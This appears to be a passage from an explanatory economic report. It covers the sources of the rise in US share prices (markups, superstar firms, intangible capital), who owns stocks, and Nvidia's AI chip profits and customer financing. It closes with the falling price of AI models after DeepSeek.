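Government statistics record output, profits and interest rates, but the effect of a change on share prices depends on how long investors expect it to last. If they expect the extra $2 of profit in the example to be permanent, the shares gain $33. If they expect it to vanish after five years, the shares gain only about $8. Greenwald and colleagues therefore split each of the owners' share, the interest rate and the reward for risk into a part that moves slowly and a part that fades quickly, and estimated both parts from how each series had behaved since 1952.

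Nobody can observe the reward for risk directly, so the economists inferred it from the part of share prices that the other three forces left unexplained, with some help from the prices of stock options, which reflect how much investors will pay for protection against a fall. A mistake elsewhere in the model can therefore show up as a change in the reward for risk. If investors in the 1990s became too optimistic, for instance, their optimism would probably appear in the model as a fall in the reward they demanded for taking risk.

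Once they had estimates of all four, the economists let one force at a time follow its actual path while holding the others still. The estimates changed as the work developed. In a draft of the paper from December 2019, Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald gave the owners' share a larger role:

| Source of the rise, 1989 to 2017 | Share of the rise, 2019 draft | Share of the rise, 2025 version | Growth per year, 2025 version |
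|---|---|---|---|
| Larger owners' share | 54% | 40% | 2.9 points |
| Economic growth | 24% | 25% | 1.8 points |
| Lower price of risk | 11% | 21% | 1.5 points |
| Lower interest rates | 11% | 14% | 1.0 point |

The draft covered the total value of companies outside finance, while the published paper uses value per person, a slightly different measure. Even so, the contribution of growth hardly changed. The division between the owners' share and the price of risk did change, and it is the hardest part to estimate. The finding that growth explains only about a quarter of the rise is therefore more reliable than the 40 percent figure.

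From 1952 to 1988, shares rose only a third as much as they did after 1989. Economic growth alone would have raised them more than that, but the other forces together pulled prices down. Most of the years covered by Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2 percent of the gain fall in this earlier period. The choice of 1989 as a dividing line also affects the comparison, since part of the later rise was a recovery from the crash of the 1970s.

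### Rising markups

One explanation for the larger owners' share is that companies gained more power to raise prices. A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups from the accounts of listed American companies, using the formula

price ÷ cost of one more unit = output elasticity × sales ÷ variable costs

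The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1 percent more labor and materials. If it is 0.85, a firm with sales of $100 and variable costs of $70 has a markup of 21 percent. If variable costs fall to $53, the markup is 60 percent. De Loecker and colleagues found that the average markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016.

If higher prices caused the rise in profits, much of that rise is a transfer from customers, who include most workers, and the deadweight loss reduces total wealth even as the stock market rises.

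The estimated rise in markups depends on which costs count as variable. James Traina (2018), in *Is Aggregate Market Power Increasing?*, included spending on marketing and management and found a much smaller rise. The distinction matters because a company with large fixed costs needs a high markup just to recover them. De Loecker and colleagues replied that overhead costs had grown but that profits had also grown, from 1 percent of sales to 8 percent, so the markups did more than cover costs.

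They also found that the markup of the median firm had not changed. The average rose because firms with high markups raised them further and because customers moved to those firms. If competition had weakened generally, ordinary firms should have been able to raise their prices too.

### Superstar firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) attributes the same pattern to the growth of a few highly productive companies. These firms pay out a smaller share of their income in wages, partly because a large firm spreads the cost of its head office over more sales. If buyers can compare products more easily, they switch to the best firms, and labor's share of national income falls even if no firm changes the share it pays in wages.

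Suppose an ordinary company pays workers $70 of every $100 it adds in value, and a superstar firm pays $50. When each produces $100, workers get $120 of the $200 total, or 60 percent. If the superstar then grows to four fifths of the market, workers get 54 percent. Whether they are worse off depends on the total. If it stays at $200, their pay falls to $108. If it rises to $230 because the superstar is more productive, their pay rises to $124.

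On this reading, the rise in share prices is a sign that wealth was created, though the gain is uneven and some firms and workers lose. Autor and colleagues tested this reading with census data covering most of the economy since 1982. They found that labor's share fell mostly because sales moved between firms, and that it fell most in industries where a few firms gained the most market share. Productivity also grew faster in those industries, which would not be expected if the leading firms had only become better at overcharging.

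A firm that grew by being better can later protect its position by other means. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon found in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019) that concentration in the 1990s came with tougher price competition and rising productivity among the leading firms. After 2000 it came with higher prices, lower investment and weaker productivity growth. So much of the gain in share prices in the 1990s could be wealth that firms created, while more of the gain since then could be wealth transferred to them.

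### Capital that the accounts miss

The third explanation is that shareholders have been earning a normal return on unrecorded investments. Companies have shifted from buildings and machines toward intangible capital, such as software, designs, brands and methods of organizing work. Much of this investment, like a bank's spending on retraining its clerks, never appears in the accounts as an asset.

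Suppose a company has $1 billion of machines and $1 billion of software that it wrote itself and never recorded as an asset. It earns $160 million a year, and its investors require a return of 8 percent. An economist who counts only the machines would expect $80 million and call the other $80 million a rent. But the company is earning a normal 8 percent return on its full $2 billion of assets. Its owners gave up dividends to pay for the software, so nobody else necessarily lost anything.

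Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, divided the gap between companies' market value and their low rate of investment in physical capital into three parts: the value of the intangible capital itself, the rents earned on physical capital, and the rents earned on intangible capital. Intangibles explained a substantial part of the gap, above all in fast-growing industries. The third part arises because intangible capital can also be a source of market power. A patent or a famous brand keeps imitators out, so its owner can earn far more from it than it cost.

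The balance between the two seems to differ by industry. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Weak Capital Investment* (2019), Crouzet and Eberly found that growth in intangibles was associated mainly with rising productivity in retailing and other consumer industries, and with rising markups in health care. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, doubted that unrecorded capital could explain the whole rise in profits. He estimated payments for capital by multiplying the recorded capital stock by the return investors required, and found that both these payments and wages had fallen as a share of output. Unrecorded capital would have to be implausibly large to account for all the remaining profit.

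Each explanation has evidence that the other two don't easily account for, and all three may operate in one company. A retailer can build better logistics software, win customers with it and then raise its prices once its rivals have closed. None of these studies divides the 40 percent among the explanations, but the evidence suggests that some of it, though not all, was a transfer.

### Who owns the shares

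The Federal Reserve estimates every quarter how household wealth is divided, by combining national totals with a detailed survey it runs every three years. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes five groups, ranked by wealth. The estimates below are for the third quarter of 2025 and draw on data from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The sources are *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and the series for the top 0.1 percent, the next 9 percent, the middle 40 percent and the bottom half. The averages assume 134 million households.

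| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds | Average holding |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 24% | about $100 million |
| Next 0.9% | 27% | about $12 million |
| Next 9% | 37% | about $1.7 million |
| Next 40% | 12% | about $120,000 |
| Bottom half | 1% | about $9,000 |

The top tenth thus owned about 87 percent, the same share as in the first quarter of 2026. Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American Families*, put it at 88 percent that November. The 40 percent of households just below the top tenth held 17.2 percent of the total in 1989 and 11.6 percent in early 2026, so their share shrank during the years when the market rose most.

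These figures leave out workplace retirement accounts, which are spread more widely. According to FRED's series on defined-contribution pensions, the same 40 percent of households held 39.5 percent of the money in such plans in early 2026. The table's figures include private corporations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page. Wealthy families own most of those, so ownership of listed companies is probably somewhat less concentrated than the table suggests. In *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, Beren (2026) reports that only 19 percent of families picked their own shares in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000.

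When income moves from wages to profits and wages fall by the same percentage for everyone, a household gains only if its share of all stocks is larger than its share of all wages. The bottom half of households owns about 1 percent of stocks but earns far more than 1 percent of wages, so it loses. Many households in the top tenth gain, even though they also earn high salaries.

Rising share prices have also made overall wealth more unequal. The top 1 percent hold 32.5 percent of U.S. household wealth, the highest share in records going back to 1989, while the bottom half hold 2.3 percent (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). Stocks made up a record third of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). In a crash as large as the one in 2000,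 households would therefore lose a larger share of their wealth than they did then, and the richest would lose the most in dollars.

### The ten largest companies

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted by market value. The ten largest made up about 19 percent of it in 1990 and 17 percent in 2015, according to Capobianco (2026) in *The Narrowing Of Focus*. In July, Greenberg (2026) put their weight at a record 43 percent in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* By early September 2026 they made up almost 40 percent of the index and earned almost 40 percent of its profits, according to a J.P. Morgan chart cited by Carlson (2026) in *It's a Concentrated World*. These 2026 figures predate the sharp fall in technology shares in early November.

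Comparing the top ten companies' share of market value with their share of profits shows whether investors pay more for their profits than for those of other companies. If the top ten have 40 percent of both, investors pay the same for a dollar of profit in either group. If they have 43 percent of the value and 40 percent of the profits, investors pay about 13 percent more for a dollar of the top ten's profit than for a dollar of the others'. That is a small premium for companies that investors expect to lead in AI. But the gap has been a concern before. Reuters' *US tech valuations stretched further as earnings contribute less* (2025) described technology companies' share of profits slipping while their weight in the index stayed near its highest in decades.

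The companies' high profits suggest that their size rests on more than hope, but the source of those profits isn't clear from their size alone. Nvidia's, for example, come largely from other companies' spending on AI chips. A large weight in an index also doesn't prove a lack of competition, because the ten companies sell different things, often worldwide, and some are rivals. Carlson points out that the ten largest companies make up about 80 percent of the South Korean market, and that among the countries he compares, only Japan and India have less concentrated markets than the United States.

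Carlson expects concentration to increase when SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic enter the index, even if AI makes the economy grow faster. Part of the increase would come from the listings themselves, as with Microsoft's listing in 1986.

### What workers would have earned otherwise

Greenwald and colleagues' 40 percent is an accounting result, the part of the rise that disappears if one holds the owners' share at its old level and leaves output unchanged. But output might have been different if the owners' share had not grown. In the superstar example, labor's share falls from 60 to 54 percent whether the total stays at $200 or rises to $230. The decomposition would treat the change in shares identically in both cases, even though workers lose $12 in the first and gain $4 in the second.

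They break even if the total rises by about 11 percent, since 60 ÷ 54 is 1.11. The dispute is therefore about whether the changes that enriched owners also made the economy at least that much larger than it would have been. The economy grew more slowly after 1989 than before, which is evidence against a large effect. But growth might have slowed even more without the leading firms, and there is no way to observe what would have happened.

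Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, give a reason to think that much of the shift was a transfer from workers to owners. Workers in unions, large firms and certain industries used to earn more than similar workers elsewhere, and this extra pay came out of company profits. They estimated that it fell from about 12 percent of the net output of nonfinancial companies in the early 1980s to about 6 percent in the 2010s. If employers simply stopped sharing profits, owners gained what workers lost, without any better product or cheaper method. Stansbury and Summers also argue that lower worker power fits the period's low unemployment and inflation better than rising monopoly power does, since monopolists would have raised prices and hired fewer people.

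The line between owners and workers is unclear. Companies pay many skilled employees partly in shares, and the founders and staff of Anthropic hold valuable stakes in the company. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan (2023), in *Human Capitalists*, found that counting such pay in full as labor income removes a large part of the measured decline in labor's share. Some of the money that seems to have moved from workers to owners therefore went to a smaller, better-paid group of workers, and those paid only in wages did not share in it.

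## Nvidia and the profits from scarce chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and it has been the biggest earner of the AI boom. In the three months to October 25, 2026, it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion. Part of that profit is a reward for better chips, and part is a transfer from buyers who couldn't get enough of them. How long such profits last depends largely on whether AI users will pay enough to cover what Nvidia's customers are spending.

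### What Nvidia earns, and from whom

Nvidia announced these results on November 17. Sales had doubled in a year, from $57.0 billion, and so had profit, from $31.9 billion. Data center equipment brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 percent of sales. Out of every $100 of sales, Nvidia spent about $25 on making the products and $8 on research and other running costs, which left $67 of operating profit. If the $25 is roughly the cost of producing one more unit, Nvidia charges four times that cost. De Loecker and colleagues found that the average listed American company charged 1.6 times that cost in 2016. Nvidia's prices have to pay for its research too, but at these volumes research takes up little of the difference between price and production cost.

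About $60.1 billion of the data center sales went to hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI cloud companies, other businesses and governments bought the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius as the clouds already running Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system.

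Three direct customers made up 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's sales in the first half of its fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Nvidia doesn't name them. Direct customers can include manufacturers that assemble servers for cloud companies, so we can't tell from these percentages who ends up with the chips.

### Design, software and scarcity

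Suppose a rival's chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for the same amount. Nvidia's chip costs $8,000 to make and does twice as much work. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for it, because the same work would otherwise take two rival chips. Nvidia's better design therefore earns it up to $12,000 per chip.

The buyer's programs also rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. If moving them to a rival's chips would cost the equivalent of $4,000 for each Nvidia chip, Nvidia can charge $24,000 and still keep the customer. If factories also can't make enough chips of any kind, buyers might bid the price up to $32,000. Nvidia would then make $24,000 on each chip, a margin of 75 percent, which is about what it reports.

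| Source of profit | Per chip | New wealth or transfer? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better design | $12,000 | New wealth, because the work takes $8,000 of resources instead of $20,000 | Rivals making equally good chips |
| Software that keeps customers | $4,000 | Some of each | Tools that run the same programs on other chips |
| Scarcity | $8,000 | Transfer from buyers | More factories |

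The software profit is new wealth to the extent that CUDA saves programmers work, and a transfer to the extent that customers pay extra only because they wrote their programs for it years ago. If everyone had started with an open standard of the same quality, they would have the same convenience and could still switch to another chipmaker.

A lower price wouldn't necessarily pass the scarcity profit on to the people who use AI. If Nvidia charged $24,000 for a chip worth $32,000, a cloud company that got one could still rent it out at the high rate that scarcity allows and keep the $8,000 difference. High prices also steer chips to the buyers who expect to gain most from them, and they encourage suppliers to expand. They do more harm when a seller deliberately holds back supply, as the textbook car maker did.

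Nvidia seems to be trying to sell as many chips as it can get. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it expected sales to grow by about 70 percent in its next fiscal year and that supply was the limit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand* (2026) reports that the company raised the figure to about 75 percent in November. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. These commitments give suppliers a reason to build factories, but while the existing factories are full, the commitments also leave less supply for rival chip makers. Some of Nvidia's profit may therefore come from having reserved the parts that competitors need.

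Suppliers are also taking a share of the scarcity profit. Nvidia expects to spend 28 or 29 percent of its sales on making its products next quarter, up from 25 percent. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have received notice of price increases on AI servers, some above 15 percent, because memory costs more. In the example, if the chip's cost rises to $10,000 and Nvidia raises its price to $35,000, the margin falls to 71 percent but the profit per chip rises to $25,000.

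Nobody knows how much of Nvidia's profit comes from each of design, software and scarcity, because nobody can observe what buyers would pay if chips were plentiful. Prices will be better evidence once factories can meet demand.

### From AI users to chip makers

A law firm pays a model company to use an AI model. The model company rents computers from a cloud provider, which buys servers full of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia pays the factories that make them. Some firms cover several of these stages. Google, for example, trains models and runs its own cloud.

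The money for the chips arrives long before the money from the users. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers, while the cloud company recovers the cost over the years in which it uses the chip. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia's customers buy about $430 billion of data center equipment a year. If they keep it for five years and want a 10 percent return, they need

$430 billion ÷ 3.79 ≈ $114 billion a year for five years

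from that one year's purchases, before paying for buildings, electricity or staff. Each further year of buying at this rate adds another $114 billion, up to about $570 billion a year. Not all of it has to come from selling AI. A company can also earn it back through better search results or more effective advertising.

Until AI brings in that much, buyers have to pay for chips with loans, money from new investors and profits from their older businesses. If AI revenue grows enough, users will eventually have paid for Nvidia's profits out of their own gains. If it doesn't, the shareholders and lenders of the cloud and model companies will have transferred the money to Nvidia's shareholders. Nvidia, like the contractors who built the railways, collects its profit either way, unless it has lent its customers the money to buy the chips.

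### Suppliers that finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer buys from the supplier. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a model company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips, and those chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker records $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of profit, but it has $2.5 billion less cash than before. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares. If the shares turn out to be worth $10 billion, the profit was real. If they turn out to be worthless, the chip maker has lost $2.5 billion, or $10 billion if it could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash.

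Nvidia's largest arrangement of this kind dates from August 2026. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes a site in Ohio where SB Energy is to build data centers drawing about 4.25 gigawatts, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Those who finance such a site want to be sure the rent will be paid, but Nvidia says many AI companies are growing faster than their credit records can support. Nvidia therefore guaranteed up to $105 billion of the cost of the land, power supply and buildings. The guarantees take effect in stages as the buildings are ready, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the site will contain only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions.

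Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to include about 1.5 million chips and bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in sales. At its current operating margin, that would yield $100 billion to $134 billion of profit, so the profit from one generation would roughly cover the largest possible loss on the guarantee. The guarantee is still risky because OpenAI is most likely to stop paying after demand for AI has collapsed, when other customers would also be canceling orders and few companies would want the empty buildings.

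The deal creates wealth if lenders were too cautious and Nvidia is a better judge of demand for the data centers. But Nvidia can already sell every chip it gets, so it gains little from an extra customer today. The guarantee secures sales in later years, when chips may no longer be scarce, and the exclusive terms keep rivals out. To that extent the deal is business stealing, and Nvidia's shareholders bear a risk that lenders did not want.

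Nvidia has many other ties to its customers. As of July, it had promised to invest $25 billion, mainly in model makers, firms that finance infrastructure and other private companies. It had also committed $36 billion to agreements with AI cloud companies under which it sells them equipment and may then collect a share of their revenue. By November its commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

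These ties affect reported profits. Nvidia earned $118.0 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, or $99.5 billion excluding a few items, nearly all of them gains in the value of shares it owns. Such gains were small in the third quarter. Cash has also lagged behind profit. In the second quarter Nvidia reported a profit of $59.7 billion but took in $24.1 billion in cash from its operations, partly because it had given some large customers longer to pay.

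In November 2026 American newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reported that the inquiry was at an early stage, that its focus was unclear and that it could end without charges. The inquiry is not evidence that Nvidia misreported its financing deals.

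### Memory chips and the price of phones

AI servers, phones and laptops all need memory chips, and new memory factories take years to build. Nvidia added $160 billion of commitments between April and July, mainly for memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the world's memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and of personal computers each to fall by about 14 percent in 2026 and further in 2027. It forecasts that shipments of phones priced under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

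The rise in the average price probably overstates the increase for any particular phone. If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $600, the average is $375. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average rises to $600 though no price has changed. The disappearance of cheap phones still hurts the people who can least afford the alternatives.

Suppose memory for a phone costs $40 more because data centers want it. Someone who buys the phone anyway loses $40 and the memory maker gains it, so that part is a transfer. Someone willing to pay only $20 more goes without and loses up to $20 of benefit, while the memory goes to a data center that was willing to pay the full $40. Total wealth grows if the data center's bid reflects what AI users will gain. If the bid reflects investors' misplaced hopes, the memory has moved to a less valuable use, and the person who went without a phone bears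 part of the loss.

### The building boom and American output

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. That is roughly $100 billion a year, less than Nvidia's worldwide data center sales in a single quarter. The figure is small because GDP counts only production within the country, and companies spend most of their data center money on imports. A $100 data center with $70 of imported equipment would add $30 to GDP.

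Rising share prices during the boom also made shareholders feel richer and spend more. Including this spending, Furman estimated the gain at about 0.6 percent. The extra spending could fade if share prices stay down.

GDP includes the work of building the data centers, which is a cost of AI rather than a benefit from it. The benefit would appear later as higher productivity, and Furman called the signs of that so far "debatable and not large". His estimates suggest that the construction boom itself has added little, but they don't settle how much wealth AI will create.

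### Were AI shares worth their price?

Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that the future income AI would bring to owners of capital in the United States was worth about $8 trillion in 2025, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). They compared this with the more than $19 trillion in value that companies involved in the AI boom had gained since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chip makers and the three largest private model companies alone had gained more than the $8 trillion estimate.

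The analysts warned that investors might be making two mistakes. The first is valuing each company as if it will win, although the companies can't all collect the same money. The second is treating temporary profits as lasting. For example, a firm might earn $24 billion a year, $8 billion of it from scarcity. If investors require a 10 percent annual return and expect all of the profit to last, the firm is worth $240 billion. If the shortage ends in three years, it is worth about $180 billion, a quarter less, although this year's profit is the same.

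Goldman's two totals don't measure quite the same thing. Some of the $19 trillion reflects businesses that have little to do with AI, and AI companies earn profits abroad that a figure for the American economy leaves out. Both facts make the shares look less overpriced. But much of the $8 trillion would go to the owners of companies that use AI rather than those that sell it, which makes the shares look more overpriced. AI companies can also gain value by taking profits from other listed firms, so their shareholders could earn more than AI adds to the income of owners as a whole.

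Goldman earns fees when companies sell shares and when investors trade them, so it benefits from a lively market. Its reassurance that valuations were not at "bubble levels" therefore deserves more suspicion than its warning that prices had run ahead of the likely gains.

AI shares fell sharply a year later. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, leaving it about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) cited worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

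Nvidia fell further. Its shares had dropped about 40 percent in a month by November 20, erasing almost a year and a half of gains, according to Tangermann's *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (2026). The decline was slower than the one-day loss of nearly $600 billion in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model. Some of the later fall had little to do with AI's prospects, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and news of the SEC inquiry had just broken. The company soon reinstated Huang, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

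Goldman's $19 trillion figure is out of date because of the sell-off, but also because Nvidia's profit and model companies' valuations have risen. On November 20, Nvidia's shares were cheaper than when the bank made its comparison, while its quarterly profit had doubled, so investors were paying less than half as much for each dollar of that profit. Goldman had valued the three largest private model companies at almost $1 trillion together, but Anthropic alone listed at $1.5 trillion. A new comparison would show more of the optimism in model companies and less in Nvidia.

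### When overpriced shares pay for lasting capital

Even if AI shares were overpriced, the boom may leave behind useful data centers and other capital. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which investors' excessive optimism leads them to fund such capital, which remains in use after prices fall. Unlike Pástor and Veronesi's explanation of booms, Caballero's requires investors to be mistaken.

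In the model, companies invest more when investors value existing capital at more than it would cost to replace. The growth rate of capital is

ψ × ln(q) − δ

where q is the price of capital divided by its replacement cost, δ is the share that wears out each year and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to the price. With Caballero's illustrative values of 0.4 for ψ and 5 percent for δ, companies only replace what wears out when q is 1.13. If optimism pushes q to 1.5, the stock of capital grows by 11 percent a year.

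The economy can settle with little AI capital or with a lot. AI does work that people used to do, which shifts income to the owners of capital. Owners save more as they get richer and accept a lower return, so an economy that already has a lot of AI capital can keep it. But investors with accurate expectations would never pay enough for capital to move the economy there from its starting point. It gets there only if investors overestimate for a while what capital earns.

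That belief fades as the evidence comes in. If investors first expect 4 extra percentage points of return, they might expect 2 after four years and 1 after twelve. The boom succeeds if companies install enough capital before the optimism runs out. Prices then drift down, but the capital stays. If the optimism fades too soon, prices crash, companies no longer replace all the capital that wears out, and the economy returns to where it began.

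Putting Caballero's illustrative values into his formulas gives the following changes after a successful boom:

| | Change from before the boom |
|---|---|
| Capital | up 31% |
| Output | up 10% |
| Owners' income from capital | up 25% |
| Wages | up 3% |
| Workers' share of output | down from 67% to 62% |

Caballero chose these values to draw his diagrams, not to match the real economy, so the table is not a forecast. Wages rise while workers' share of income falls, which can also happen when superstar firms grow. AI adds to the supply of labor, which alone would lower wages, but the boom also gives workers more ordinary machines and buildings, which raises wages.

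Investors bear the losses. They cut their own spending to pay for the capital, earn less on it than they expected, and see its price fall. If they were optimistic enough, they end up worse off than if there had been no boom, even when the boom succeeds. Wages never fall below their starting level, even when the boom fails.

Workers are protected in the model because it leaves out workers who own shares, unemployment, and banks that could fail. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) warns that people who own no AI shares would still bear some of the risk of a downturn, as people without railway shares did after 1873.

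The model also assumes that only 5 percent of capital wears out each year. That may be realistic for a data center's buildings and power lines, but its chips lose value much faster. If 20 percent wore out each year, q would have to be 1.65 just to keep the capital stock constant, and much of the capital bought during the boom would be gone within a few years of a crash.

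## DeepSeek and the falling price of AI models

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models and cost far less to use. Investors feared that if good AI needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Nvidia's sales kept growing, but the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen so fast that the companies that make the models may have only a few months to profit from each advance.

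### What the fall in Nvidia's shares measured

DeepSeek's reputation for cheapness came partly from its report in December 2024 that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, had used about $5.6 million worth of computing. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, but it was still far below what most people believed American companies were spending. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gave V3 an average score of 94.1 on several standard tests of ability, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, DeepSeek released R1 sooner than many American companies released their reasoning models.

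If investors want a 10 percent return, a fall of $589 billion in Nvidia's market value means they expect the company to earn about $59 billion a year less permanently. If the same AI takes fewer chips, that $589 billion passes from Nvidia's shareholders to the firms and people who use AI, as it did when competition cut the price in the translation example. Society as a whole gains, because nobody has to make the extra chips. The fall would have meant destroyed wealth only if AI had become less useful, which a cheaper model doesn't cause.

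Investors were also wrong about Nvidia's prospects. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an article by the investment firm Wing, reports that eighteen months later Nvidia's order book had doubled to $1 trillion. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia earned more than the yearly shortfall implied by the fall. People who sold their shares that day lost money to the buyers. But Nvidia's later success doesn't prove that DeepSeek helped it, since demand for chips might have grown just as fast without R1.

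Nvidia now gives away AI models itself. It is expanding Nemotron, its family of open models, hoping that AI that businesses can customize will sell more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A chip maker gains when models become cheap, much as a car maker gains from cheap gasoline.

### Do cheaper models mean more computing?

On the day of the fall, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again". In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons had argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power found so many new uses. Whether the same happens with AI depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose engineers cut the computing behind each AI answer to a tenth, and the price falls by as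 much:

| Price elasticity | Answers people buy | Total computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.3 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | 1.3 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Nvidia's investors had in effect bet on the first row. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies there often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Because the model is the same, differences in its quality can't explain why one host sells more than another. Demirer and colleagues tracked each host's daily sales and found an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

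The elasticity for the market as a whole must be lower, because some of a cheap host's extra sales come from more expensive hosts. OpenRouter's software also automatically steers requests toward cheap hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that lower prices do not increase total spending on AI models in the short run. They allowed that companies might respond more over several years, as they find new uses.

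Use of AI models has grown enormously. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. Google handled 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as in May 2024, although Wing's figure includes free and internal use. The typical request on OpenRouter also became about four times as long between late 2023 and late 2025. If the short-run elasticity is around one or less, much of this growth probably came from better models, new kinds of work such as programming, and businesses that needed time to adopt AI. Nadella may have been right that use would grow, even if lower prices were not the main cause.

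### The price of a fixed level of ability

The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. That is about 32-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has estimated that the price of a fixed level of ability typically falls about fiftyfold a year.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a much slower decline. It estimated that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, with prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. The difference probably arises because economy models have improved. Those sold in 2026 are far more capable than those sold in 2023, so the fall in their price understates how much less buyers pay for the same ability.

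The thousandfold figure may be too high for a different reason. It relies on benchmarks, and training data can include benchmark questions, so a cheap model that matches GPT-4's score may do worse at real work. Even if this exaggerated the decline tenfold, the price would still have fallen a hundredfold.

Most buyers have used the lower prices to get better models. The average price that OpenRouter customers paid for the text they sent to models stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while the typical ability of the models they used, on an index from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Companies with closed models, which they keep on their own or their partners' computers, also tend to leave an old model's price alone and launch a better one at about the same price. But *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models,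 by 80 percent in July 2026.

Nordhaus assumed that innovators lose about 20 percent of their advantage a year. The makers of AI models seem to lose theirs much faster. The fall in prices isn't an exact measure of this loss, because it partly reflects lower costs, and a seller whose costs fall along with its price can keep its margin.

### Leaders change, but most customers stay

Anthropic's models handled half of the tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025. Google's handled just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and DeepSeek's share peaked at 20 percent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, led for a time after releasing a popular coding model in August. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February.

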